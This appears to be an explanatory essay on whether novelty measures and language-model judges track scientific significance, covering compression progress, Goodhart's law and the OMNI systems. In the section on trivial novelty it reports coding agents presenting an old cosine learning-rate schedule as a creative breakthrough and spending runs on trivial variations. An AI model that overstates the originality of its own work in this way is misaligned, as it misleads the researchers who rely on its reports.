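# Whether Computational Measures of Novelty Track Scientific Significance

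## What novelty, interestingness and significance mean

A computational measure of novelty is a formula or trained model that gives a scientific item, such as a paper, a theorem or a planned experiment, a numerical score for how far it departs from what people already know. Scholars who study science use such measures to follow how fields develop and to help evaluate research. Engineers now also build them into "AI scientists", which are chains of language-model programs that propose research ideas, run experiments and write up the results. Most of these chains include a novelty check, and according to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), this check determines which ideas go on to receive computing time and human attention. Researchers disagree about how closely a high score is related to scientific importance, and some of the disagreement arises because "novelty", "interestingness"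 and "significance" are near-synonyms in everyday speech.

A hypothetical laboratory that studies how the body handles sugar can illustrate the differences between novelty, interestingness and significance. Its basic procedure is the oral glucose tolerance test, in which a volunteer drinks 75 grams of glucose and a nurse then takes blood samples to track the rise and fall of blood glucose. A program that suggests work for this laboratory produces four candidates.

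- The 80-gram test: run the usual procedure with 80 grams of glucose in place of 75.
- The random table: ten thousand numbers from a random-number generator, laid out like blood readings.
- The renamed rule: a "new model" for the total area under a glucose curve, which cuts the area into strips between one blood sample and the next and adds up the strips.
- The bridge: evidence that an equation heart specialists already use for the pulse's recovery after exercise also describes how the blood clears glucose.

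Three of these examples are invented, but the renamed rule is real. In 1994 the nutrition scholar Mary Tai published it in the journal *Diabetes Care* as "Tai's model". If *g*ᵢ is the glucose reading at time *t*ᵢ, each strip under the glucose curve has the area (*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ)(*g*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ₊₁)/2. This is the trapezoidal rule, which undergraduates learn in calculus and Babylonian astronomers used before 50 BCE. Tai apparently did not know this, and neither the referees nor the editors noticed. Several scholars wrote to the journal to object.

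### The three terms

Novelty is how far an item differs from a stated body of earlier items. *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) defines it in much the same way, and adds that almost every measure gauges novelty only within some local context, because no knowledge base covers every discipline and period. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) denies that papers have any intrinsic novelty. Tai's model, for example, may well have been new compared with the back issues of a diabetes journal, but not compared with a calculus textbook, since the method was two thousand years old. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) also counts unseen combinations of known elements as novel, which includes the bridge, since both of its halves are old.

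Interestingness is how worthwhile an item seems to pursue next, judged before anyone knows the outcome. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, appeal to ordinary speech, in which people call a thing interesting when they feel that it holds further secrets. An unexplained blue tint in a flask is interesting to a chemist even if the cause turns out to be poor washing. Such a judgement is called *ex ante*, meaning that it uses only what is available when a result or idea first appears, before anyone has used it.

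Significance is what a result contributes to a science, as judged by those who work in it and as shown by the later work it makes possible. Significance can take a long time to become clear. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity was already as novel as it would ever be when it was published in the 1860s, but it began to be recognised only 34 years later, as Zhao and Zhang recount.

Novelty, interestingness and significance can each occur without the others. A count of the grains of sand in a particular jar would be novel, but nobody wants to know it. A second clinical trial that confirms the first has little novelty, but it may be what doctors were waiting for. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) describes similar cases in mathematics. A better way of stating known facts can be valuable because it shortens many proofs, even though it contains nothing novel, while a dull generalisation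 is new but takes only routine work to prove. Usefulness doesn't show that a result is novel either. In 2024, *The relationship between heart rate variability and glucose clearance* still used "Tai's Mathematical Model" to compute areas under glucose curves because it copes with uneven gaps between samples. The model is the trapezoidal rule, which was already useful before Tai published it in 1994.

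### Trivial novelty

Trivial novelty is difference that scores high on some measure but scientists do not value. It takes three forms, and the laboratory's list contains one example of each.

The 80-gram test is an *easy variation*. The 81-gram and 82-gram tests could follow, and they are technically untried too. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of a learning program that could spend forever rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Coding agents do something similar in real research. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave such agents twelve hours to improve published machine-learning models on 20 scientific benchmarks. If an agent found a helpful change to a model's internal arithmetic in the first hour, it would often spend the rest of the run testing that change with different random starting values and training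 step sizes.

The random table is *noise that cannot be learned*. Each random table differs from every other, so there are always new ones. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber compares an observer in a dark room, which is perfectly predictable, with one watching white noise on a screen, which is perfectly unpredictable. He calls both the room and the noise boring because neither observer has anything left to learn.

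Tai's model belongs to the *familiar ideas that look new*. This form is the hardest to catch because the reader has to know the original. Zhong and colleagues found it in the agents' own reasoning. Across several runs, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, presented a cosine learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough, although it is a long-established method of reducing the size of the training steps as training goes on.

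### How three measures would order the list

Nobody can measure significance directly, so anyone who wants a number has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a medical algorithm that used patients' recent healthcare costs as a proxy for how much at risk they were. Costs and risk usually go together, but they are different things.

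Three proxies would probably order the laboratory's list as follows, with 1 for the highest score.

| Candidate | Distance score | Prediction-error score | Well-read judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-gram test | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Random table | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Renamed rule | 2 or 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bridge | 2 or 3 | 2 | 1 |

A distance score measures how far a new document is from its nearest earlier neighbours. A program first turns each document's text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents with similar content lie close together. The 80-gram test scores low because it is very close to the 75-gram papers. The random table resembles no existing paper, so it scores highest, assuming the program accepts it at all. Second place depends on the collection of earlier papers and on the wording. If the collection holds only diabetes research, nothing in it is close to the trapezoidal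 rule, and a few newly coined terms could make the renamed rule score higher than the bridge. A wider collection would help, though perhaps less than one might hope, because Liu and Zhai found that distance scores detect copies and paraphrases almost perfectly but have much more trouble when the overlap is in the ideas and spread over several papers.

A prediction-error score measures how badly a trained model predicts the item. The renamed rule ranks last because it gives exactly the same areas as the old rule. The 80-gram test gives a curve slightly different from the expected one. The bridge produces real errors in a model that has not learned the link between pulse and glucose, but those errors shrink as the model learns it. The errors on the random table never shrink, so it always ranks first.

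Several better-known formulas are meant to capture that difference between errors that shrink and errors that do not. *Learning progress* is the recent change in how well a learner predicts or performs. *Compression progress* is the number of bits a learner saves in describing all its data after it finds a new regularity. *Bayesian surprise* is the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing evidence *x*, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ *p*(*h*|*x*) log [*p*(*h*|*x*)/*p*(*h*)], summed over the hypotheses *h*. The random table should score close to zero on all three. Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish among objects that are random relative to what a learner already holds, objects with regularities of their own, and objects that make the learner's older data shorter to describe. They call only the last kind "interesting in context". The bridge would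 be of that kind, because a single equation now covers two sets of measurements.

A well-read judge ranks the bridge first, recognises the trapezoidal rule, and discards the table. The 80-gram test comes second only because it would yield a small fact that nobody had. In current systems the judge is often a machine judge, a language model prompted to score or compare ideas, questions or papers. It is built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad human-made data. Engineers call a foundation model a model of interestingness when they prompt it to identify which tasks or ideas people would find interesting, as Zhang and colleagues did.

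Such judges are given instructions meant to keep trivial novelty from scoring well. The judge in *NanoResearch* (2026) scores ideas from 1 to 10 and is told to mark down parameter tuning and similar small changes, so anything like the 80-gram test should score near the bottom. The judges in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) can search the web and must name the earlier papers they compare against. They score distance from earlier work separately from obviousness, because a method can be far from everything published and still be obvious. Both approaches depend on the judge being well read. Knowing one field well may not be enough, since the referees at *Diabetes Care* presumably knew a lot about diabetes.

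### Ranking and steering

Any of these scores can be used to rank items that people have already made, such as the papers in an archive, or to steer a search, in which a program generates candidates, keeps those with the highest scores and often builds the next round on them. An open-ended search is the extreme case of steering. It has no fixed goal, and its designers want it to keep producing new and worthwhile things. Most of the dispute about computational measures is about whether a score's success at ranking is evidence that it can steer a search.

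Researchers usually report how well a score ranks items in one of two ways. A *correlation* measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such tendency. For yes-or-no outcomes, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a selected item above an unselected one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gangloff tested how well computable features identify the theorems that contributors to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, list as main results. A combination of features available in advance reached an AUROC of 0.78, so a listed theorem outranked an unlisted one from the same area in 78% of pairs. The length of the proof divided by the length of the statement reached 0.685 alone.

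If the bridge is the one item on the laboratory's list that scientists would select, the prediction-error score ranks it above the 80-gram test and the renamed rule but below the random table. That is two of three pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 0.67, which is about as good as Gangloff's length ratio. Yet a program that takes the top item from this list would take the random table every time. The AUROC doesn't reflect this failure because it averages over all pairs, while a search depends on the top of the list.

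The problem hardly arises in an archive, because authors do not write papers made of random digits and referees would not accept them. A search has no such safeguard unless someone builds one in. Suppose that a program produces one random table in every thousand items and sensible ideas otherwise, and that the tables always get the highest scores. If we select the best of ten items, the chance of selecting a table is about 1%. It rises to 63% for the best of a thousand and above 99.99% for the best of ten thousand. The tables hardly change the AUROC over the program's whole output, because they make up only a thousandth of it. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a search selects for high values. *Drift* is the movement of a search towards items that score well on the proxy but have little of the wanted quality.

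Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as quoted by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They find that the damage depends on how often the measure and the true goal disagree by a very large amount. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target, but that this does not mean that every proxy will fail when optimised. Someone has to test the proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face.

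### Four positions

Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued since the early 1990s that a formula can identify what is worth learning by measuring progress in prediction or compression. Vincent Herrmann has joined him in the recent work.

Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune doubt in *OMNI* that any hand-made formula can capture interestingness. They hold that models trained on human writing have already learned a sense of what people find interesting. A related view is that a model can learn importance from citations.

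Others expect any measure, learned or hand-made, to end up rewarding trivial novelty once a search optimises it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant supplied much of the theory behind this view by classifying the ways useful measures fail under optimisation. Liu and Zhai raise the same concern about AI scientists, which could end up optimising for ideas that only look novel. Zhang and colleagues partly agree, since they use Goodhart's law to argue against formulas but propose a trained model as the solution.

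The remaining position is that significance depends on the observer and becomes known only later. Hughes and colleagues, whom Gangloff cites, call a system open-ended if its output stays new and learnable for a given observer. Zhao and Zhang describe research on surprise in which the same paper can be novel to one reader and familiar to another. Mendel's work, recognized only after 34 years, is the standard example of delayed recognition.

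## The case that a formula can identify what is worth learning

Schmidhuber's argument for a formula is that scientists are looking for ways to compress what they observe. He calls an unusually large reduction in length a discovery. Ideally, physicists would find the shortest computer program that reproduces all their observations, but no general method finds the shortest program for given data. They therefore study one small part of the world at a time and look for a law that describes it in fewer bits than the best law so far. Newton's law of gravity fits into a short piece of code that makes a record of falling apples far shorter, because most of each apple's path follows from the law. Einstein's general relativity shortened the record again by explaining many of the deviations from Newton's predictions.

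Schmidhuber turns this description into a design for a machine that stores everything it observes and keeps trying to compress the whole record. The machine receives an internal reward for every bit it saves, and a second component learns by trial and error which actions lead to such rewards. This second component ends up looking for things that the compressor "does not yet know but can easily learn" (*Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity*, 2010).

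On this theory, data are beautiful to an observer if they take few bits to describe, and interesting while that number is still falling. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) accordingly defines interestingness as the first derivative of beauty. A song the listener has just heard ten times in a row may be beautiful, but the listener has nothing left to learn from it. A song in a completely unfamiliar style seems arbitrary. The listener should choose a song strange enough to contain a new pattern and familiar enough for the pattern to be learnable.

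None of this requires a human to say what matters. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past helps to predict the future, and so helps with whatever goals come up later. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful.

### From visit counts to compression progress

Compression progress is the last in a series of formulas, each fixing a fault in a simpler one. The simplest is a visit count, which gives an object a higher value the fewer times the learner has encountered it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that a learner that can reach every object many times will eventually visit them all equally often and stop learning. If there are more objects than the learner can ever encounter, almost every count is zero, and someone has to decide which objects are similar enough to share a count. The 80-gram glucose test then counts as new or old depending on whether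 that person groups it with the 75-gram tests.

Prediction error replaces the count with a model. The learner predicts what it will observe, and the reward is the size of its mistake:

*r* = ‖prediction − observation‖

Schmidhuber described a system of this kind in 1990, assuming that a large error meant the predictor was about to improve. That assumption fails when errors never shrink, as with the random table. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing only static, and have since designed experiments around it.

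Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes a learner's beliefs, so noise stops producing a reward once the learner knows that it is noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the size of the change, in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. Suppose that a learner thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and the first toss comes up tails. The probability of "fair" goes from ½ to 1, so the surprise is 1 × log₂ (1 ÷ ½), or 1 bit. Later tosses are still unpredictable, but they change no beliefs, so their surprise is zero. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used this reward in 1995. In 2005, Baldi and Itti found that it explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches. AutoDiscovery, a recent data-analysis system, uses it to choose hypotheses.

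Bayesian surprise is limited because the learner can only come to believe hypotheses it already considers. For example, a short program can compute every digit of π, but the digits look random to a learner whose hypotheses are all about how often each digit occurs.

Learning progress needs no list of hypotheses. It compares the learner's error *e* before and after training:

*r* = *e*(before) − *e*(after)

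Schmidhuber proposed a reward for improvement in a learner's predictions in 1991, before the Bayesian version. The reward is usually small for noise. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) criticise its simplest form, which compares errors on the latest observation before and after one training step. They argue that a single observation is an unreliable guide, and that the reward does not measure whether the step made the learner worse at things it had already learned. Their formula subtracts an estimate of the error that will remain after training, which leaves the error that the learner can still remove.

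Learning progress also ignores the size of the model. A large enough network can memorise a series of coin flips, and its error then falls to zero although it has found no rule. Compression progress deals with this by using a *two-part code*. The cost of data *D* under a model *M* is

*C* = *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*)

where *L*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to write down the model and *L*(*D*|*M*) is the number needed for everything the model fails to predict. The reward is the fall in the total:

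*r* = *C*(old model) − *C*(new model)

The learner has to test both models on its whole history so far. A model that forgets an old lesson therefore needs more bits to encode that history, and the learner is rewarded for every old record that a new idea shortens. Schmidhuber also gives a version that takes running time into account, in which saving one bit counts as much as halving the time the program takes.

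### Three strings of 1,000 bits

Suppose a learner studies three strings, each 1,000 bits long. The first is a record of random coin flips. The second repeats a pattern the learner has seen before. The third looks random but follows a rule the learner has not yet found.

| String | Bits before study | Bits after study | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Known pattern | 20 | 20 | 0 |
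| Hidden rule | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

The final 150 bits might consist of 60 that state the rule and 90 that list the string's exceptions to it. The formula rewards only the discovery of the hidden rule, and only once, because another round of study would start and finish at 150 bits.

The other formulas would do worse here. An efficient code uses more bits to describe what the model doesn't expect, so the bit counts can also serve as prediction errors. A learner rewarded for prediction error would at first get equal reward from the coin flips and the hidden rule, but once it had learned the rule, it would return to the coin flips permanently. A learner rewarded for learning progress might memorise the flips, which would reduce its error by 1,000 bits and earn more reward than finding the rule. The two-part code doesn't reward memorising the flips because a model that contains 1,000 coin flips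 is about 1,000 bits long.

However, the learner finds out the saving only after studying the data. Before that, the coin flips and the hidden rule both take up 1,000 bits, and the learner cannot tell from the table which one to choose.

### Predicting progress before the effort

A system that explores on its own must decide how to use its computing time, and it can't train on everything to see what helps. It could train a second model to predict its progress, but this is also difficult because what the system can still learn from an object changes as it improves, each example of progress requires a training run, and it is hard to tell which data produced the progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress on an object predicts future progress, even when the learner has no information about the object's content.

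Their tool is the *complexity-runtime profile*. For a string *x* and a limit of *r* computing steps, the profile gives the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* within *r* steps. When the limit is low, the shortest program just contains a copy of *x*, so the profile of the hidden-rule string starts at about 1,000 bits. If a 400-bit program can produce the string in ten thousand steps and a 150-bit program can do so in a million, the profile drops at ten thousand steps and again at a million. Each drop is a breakthrough that more computation makes possible. Someone who has followed the profile up to some limit wants to know whether it will drop again.

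The answer depends on which strings are likely to turn up in the first place. Under the *Length prior*, a monkey types the string itself, so all strings of the same length are equally likely. Under the *Algorithmic prior*, the monkey types a program and the string is whatever the program outputs, which favours strings that have short programs. For both priors, Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the probability of another drop is roughly

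2^−(*t* − *m*)

where *m* is the position of the last drop and *t* is the point the observer has reached. Each further unit without a drop halves the chance of another one, and the expected saving shrinks at the same rate. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter by comparison. This is a surprising result, because practical curiosity systems often prefer the tasks on which recent progress was largest.

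The expected saving differs greatly between the two priors. Suppose the best description so far takes 1,000 bits and the observer has reached *t* = 200. If another drop comes, the observer should expect it to save about 2 bits under the Length prior and about 400 under the Algorithmic prior. A drop is also about 800 times more likely under the Algorithmic prior, so the expected saving is about 160,000 times larger. Even under the Algorithmic prior, the expected saving becomes tiny after a long stagnation. Under a third prior, the *Speed prior*, which also penalises slow programs, the chance of another drop is close to zero.

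In the proofs, *t* and *m* count bits of model complexity, so the "time" since the last breakthrough is not clock time. Converting these bits into computing steps involves the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. That function grows faster than any computable function, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible. The formula also has an error term that grows with the logarithm of the string's length, so it is uninformative about short stagnations.

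Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the pattern on programs that a computer can actually run. They chose three very different systems, each of which can in principle carry out any computation. 2-Tag systems rewrite a string of letters by fixed rules, Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells, and Brainfuck is a programming language with only eight instructions. They ran every program up to a certain size:

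- about 120 million 2-Tag systems, with rules of up to 13 letters in total
- about 34 million starting patterns for Rule 110, of up to 25 bits on a row of 512 cells
- about 2.3 billion Brainfuck programs of up to 11 instructions.

Each program ran for at most 100,000 steps. If several programs produced the same output at different speeds, the researchers could draw a profile for that output. In all three systems, the average remaining saving shrank as more steps passed since the last drop. A recent drop was an especially good sign of further savings under the Algorithmic prior. Results under the Speed prior were less pessimistic than in the proofs, particularly for Rule 110, where no very fast programs exist.

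These tests are good evidence that recent progress predicts further progress in simple computations. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber knew the best description available at each step because they ran every short program, whereas a scientific field knows only the best one it has found. They assume that a well-calibrated learner stays close to the optimum. They also suspect that in structured domains such as biology or the weather, where each discovery uncovers new puzzles, a long history of progress may be a better guide than the latest step.

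A chemist would object that it is strange to judge a problem by the shape of a curve without considering the problem's content. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that considering the content amounts to choosing a different prior. Many drops should be likely under the prior for a string that represents a mathematical proof, and few under the prior for a string known to be noisy. This seems right, but the judgment then depends heavily on the prior, which somebody has to supply or a model has to learn.

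### From the learner's savings to a science's

Even a learner that could predict perfectly how many bits it would save might not find what is significant for a science. To do that, its own record would have to represent the science's record, and the number of bits saved would have to measure importance.

The record is a problem because progress is relative to the learner. Schmidhuber regards this as a strength of the theory, since it explains why people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schoenberg more than people who haven't. But a student who learns Newton's law saves an enormous number of bits without adding anything to physics. Mary Tai presumably saved many too when she rediscovered the trapezoidal rule. One solution would be to choose a better-informed observer, whose record includes the whole literature, so that rediscoveries save nothing. A language model trained on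 scientific papers is perhaps the nearest thing available, because predicting text and compressing it are closely related. But its record would contain stock phrases as well as findings, and a bit saved on either would count the same.

The same problem arises with measurements. Suppose 1,000 patients receive a drug and 1,000 receive a placebo, and 50 people die in the drug group and 100 in the placebo group. A model with a separate death rate for each group can record the deaths in about 13 fewer bits than a model with one rate for everybody, and stating the second rate uses some of that saving. If the hospital's scanner puts the same 1,000-bit label on every image, a program that stores the label once will save far more by the second image. Schmidhuber separates the curiosity reward from external rewards for reaching goals that people set, and lets a machine add the two. The value of a patient's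 life could then enter as an external reward, but the formula for curiosity would not measure significance by itself.

Compression progress can also give rewards at the wrong time. Astronomers who found deviations from Newton's predictions made the record of the sky longer, since each deviation needed extra bits. The record became shorter only when general relativity explained the deviations. A forward-looking measure could in principle assign the deviations some value, if it could distinguish them from telescope errors.

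Pure mathematics is an easier test case because it involves no patients or scanners. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) proposes that a good list of theorems is short but allows many other statements to be proved in, say, *k* steps or fewer. A new theorem is useful to the extent that it improves the list. An ugly variant of a known theorem makes the list longer without bringing any new statements within *k* steps of proof. Joining many theorems together with "and" does not help either, because the result is about as long as the separate theorems. The proposal is a good answer to the worry that a formula would favour easy variations, but it is still an untested hypothesis, and the paper leaves the value of theorems in applications to later work.

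In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured compression in Mathlib by comparing the length of each entry as written with its length after replacing every defined term with its definition, down to primitive symbols. The typical written length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens however many layers of definitions lie underneath. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest entry reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Aksenov and colleagues argue that the mathematics people value lies in the small part of formal mathematics that definitions shorten this much. But Mathlib contains only what people chose to include, so the result does not show how much other mathematics is just as compressible but of no interest to anyone.

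### Uncomputability and compressible trivia

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No program can compute this length for every string, which rules out the ideal form of the measure. Schmidhuber concedes in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* that the theoretically optimal versions are "not necessarily practical". But the reward can still be computed, because it compares two compressors that the learner actually has, and a computer can run both.

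Mathematics also has substitutes that take less computation. Aksenov and colleagues count only the savings from definitions. A computer can check these quickly, but finding the best definitions still takes a lot of computation. Bengio and Whitammer suggest estimating a theorem's usefulness from how often people use it, but that information is not available when the theorem first appears.

An approximate measure will miss some important patterns but will rarely detect one that isn't there. If a program shortens a record, even after counting the program's own length, the record contains a pattern. If the program fails to shorten it, the record may still contain a pattern that the program cannot find, as with the digits of π.

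A real regularity can still be trivial. Aksenov and colleagues define one kind of mathematical interest as the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement, and they show how uninteresting theorems can score highly. One example is the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than *k* symbols. The statement stays short even when *k* is huge, because a few symbols can define a huge number. But Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof's length must be at least on the order of √*k*. A search for high ratios could produce such theorems forever, and few mathematicians would care about any one of them.

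Aksenov and colleagues propose a fix based on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so that a theorem also scores well if other high-scoring results depend on it. They have not yet compared their measures systematically with human judgements. Gangloff's similar length ratio had only modest success, and it ranked theorems that people had already chosen to write down.

Schmidhuber relies on boredom to keep the learner from pursuing trivia. Once the learner knows a regularity, further examples bring no reward, so a machine that rearranged silverware would soon have to move on to something else. This works when the variations share a rule, but not when each has its own. Suppose a thousand blank files are each scrambled with a different short password. Each file looks random until the learner finds its password, and then it can be compressed to a few dozen bits. Knowing one password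 doesn't help find the next, so the thousandth file brings as much reward as the first. The learner would carry on if the passwords were easy to guess, but would abandon the files if they were so hard to guess that other things took less computation to compress.

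## The case that models trained on human writing and citations can judge importance

A person who had unlocked three of those scrambled files would probably get bored and leave the other 997 alone. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a formula can capture this boredom. They cite about twenty earlier papers on programs that optimise some measure of novelty, diversity or curiosity, and argue that such programs often satisfy the measure without producing what the researchers wanted. People find it much easier to recognise an interesting problem than to define what makes it interesting. Zhang and colleagues compare this to "I know it when I see it", which the American judge Potter Stewart wrote in 1964 instead of defining obscenity.

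Zhang and colleagues propose using judgements that people have already written down instead of a formula. People constantly write about what fascinates or bores them, usually without trying to define interestingness. Zhang and colleagues argue that a foundation model absorbs human ideas of what is interesting by learning to predict this text. An engineer can then describe a situation to the model and ask whether it is interesting. The answer could reflect things that a formula leaves out, such as a hunch that a skill will be useful much later. Children at play, for example, acquire skills without knowing what they will need them for.

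### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI is a method for training an agent, which here means a program that learns by trial and error to act in a simulated world. The world offers far more tasks than the agent has time to practise. At regular intervals, OMNI therefore works out how often the agent should practise each one:

1. It tests the agent on every task and calculates learning progress from its success rates. Falls count as well as rises, so the agent returns to skills it is losing. Early improvement counts most: going from 0% to 10% counts about forty times as much as going from 90% to 100%.
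2. It gives each task a weight that increases with learning progress.
3. It uses a language model to sort the tasks into interesting and boring ones. The task that the agent does best goes on the interesting list. The language model reads this list as a description of what the agent can already do, and says which of the remaining tasks are boring. The agent's best task among those left over joins the interesting list, and the model looks at the rest again, until every task has a label.
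4. It multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.
5. It picks tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

If an agent is best at collecting wood, the language model should label "collect 2 wood", "collect 3 wood" and so on as boring, and "place table" might be the next task on the interesting list. If the agent has recently made equal progress at placing a table and at collecting two pieces of wood, it will practise placing a table a thousand times as often.

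OMNI keeps part of the formula approach. It uses learning progress to determine which tasks are at the right level of difficulty, and a language model to remove the easy variations that learning progress would let through.

### Tests in three simulated worlds

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. They chose 15 of the game's tasks as the interesting ones. They then added 90 numerical repeats, such as collecting between 2 and 10 pieces of coal, and 1,023 tasks designed so that the agent always failed, to represent things far beyond its current ability. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, labelled the tasks.

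The second world, BabyAI, is a grid of small rooms where the agent carries out up to five instructions in a row, such as going to a ball and then opening a door. This gives 1,364 tasks, which GPT-4 labelled. The third, AI2-THOR, is a realistic three-dimensional kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the code that checks whether the agent has done them.

In each world, Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with random choice and with learning progress alone, and ran each method ten times. The table gives the median number of tasks the agent learned. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or at least 60% of the time in the kitchen.

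| Method | Crafter, the 15 chosen tasks | Crafter, all tasks | BabyAI | AI2-THOR kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress alone | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

OMNI was significantly better than learning progress alone in all three worlds. In Crafter, its average success rate on the 15 chosen tasks was 78%, against 52% for learning progress. It also learned more of the repeats than learning progress did, though it hardly practised them, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting one piece of wood can usually collect a second. BabyAI was very hard for every method, and even OMNI's average success rate over all the tasks was below 1%.

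These results show that an agent learns faster if it skips repeats, but not that GPT-3 can judge what people find interesting. Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance which tasks were interesting and more or less gave GPT-3 the answers. In one of the three worked examples in its prompt, the agent can already collect wood, and the answer given is that collecting one, two or three pieces of wood is not interesting. A simple program that ignored the numbers and looked for duplicates could have done the same. The BabyAI prompt also includes examples that label recombinations of known instructions as boring.

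OMNI did almost as well with a language model as with a filter that Zhang and colleagues built by hand from their own list of interesting tasks. This is good evidence that a language model can apply a rule about repetition. But the list reflected the researchers' opinion, and they did not ask anyone else to rate the tasks.

The kitchen test avoids this problem because GPT-4 had no list or worked examples, but the comparison was uneven in another way. The other two methods drew on randomly assembled tasks, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread, while GPT-4 suggested simpler ones like "Pick up the knife". Each method's score also counted only the tasks it had tried. OMNI's 13 tasks may therefore mean that GPT-4 is good at choosing tasks of a suitable difficulty, which is useful but different from choosing interesting ones.

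### OMNI-EPIC and its generated worlds

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed both the fixed list and the fixed world. The system writes the code for each new environment, including the rewards, and then trains a simulated robot in it. The robot is modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars* and can drive, turn and jump.

Each round, the program picks a random task from an archive of earlier tasks, including ones the robot failed. It finds the most similar tasks and prompts a language model for a new and interesting one that is neither too easy nor too hard. A language model then writes the simulation and gets up to five attempts to fix code that does not run. Before training, a second model of interestingness compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the program discards the task if the result is "boring". The robot trains on the remaining tasks. If it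 fails at one, a language model can modify the task, for example by making it easier, and the robot tries again a limited number of times.

Faldor and colleagues compare the second check to how researchers work. A scientist often gets an idea from a handful of papers, then has to search the rest of the literature to find out whether it is new. They add that language models are often better at evaluating a solution than at producing one.

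The system produced a wide range of tasks. In one run of 200 rounds, Faldor and colleagues saved time by assuming that the robot would succeed at every task. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, but later ones included moving platforms, levers, and a construction site where the robot had to sort bricks, metal and wood while avoiding a bulldozer. There were also groups of similar tasks, such as several that involved fetching something and bringing it back but differed in the surroundings, the number of objects and the time limit (three minutes in one, five in another). Faldor and colleagues regard these as interesting variations, whereas in Crafter a change in the number of objects made a task boring.

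In a shorter run with real training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second check rejected only one. One task it learned was crossing a bridge with both gaps and moving segments, which combined two bridges it could already cross. Yet in an additional Crafter test, Zhang and colleagues counted any combination of two known tasks as boring. Handling two hazards on one bridge is arguably a bigger step than doing two known tasks in a row, so both decisions may be reasonable. Still, they show how much the result depends on the researchers' definition of boring, even across two papers that Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune both worked on.

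Faldor and colleagues used two numerical measures. For the first, they embedded each task, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and counted the grid squares that contained at least one task. The full system filled significantly more squares than a version without the models of interestingness. This is a kind of distance score, though, so it measures how varied the tasks are, not whether they are worth doing. The second measure counted tasks that were suitably difficult, that the system eventually solved, and that a language model rated as interesting compared with the earlier ones. This count rose throughout the runs and was again highest for the full system. But the full system also uses a language model to select interesting tasks, so it ought to do well on a measure that relies on a language model's ratings.

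The paper's human evaluation tested the system's success detector, the code that decides whether the robot has completed its task, such as reaching the far side of a bridge. The 50 participants agreed with the detector 72.7% of the time. This figure measures how reliably the system recognises success and doesn't show whether people found the tasks interesting.

### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use a source of human judgement closer to science. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure a paper's impact by the citations it is expected to receive over time. David Hume argued that a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Tong and colleagues see citations as an imperfect verdict of this kind.

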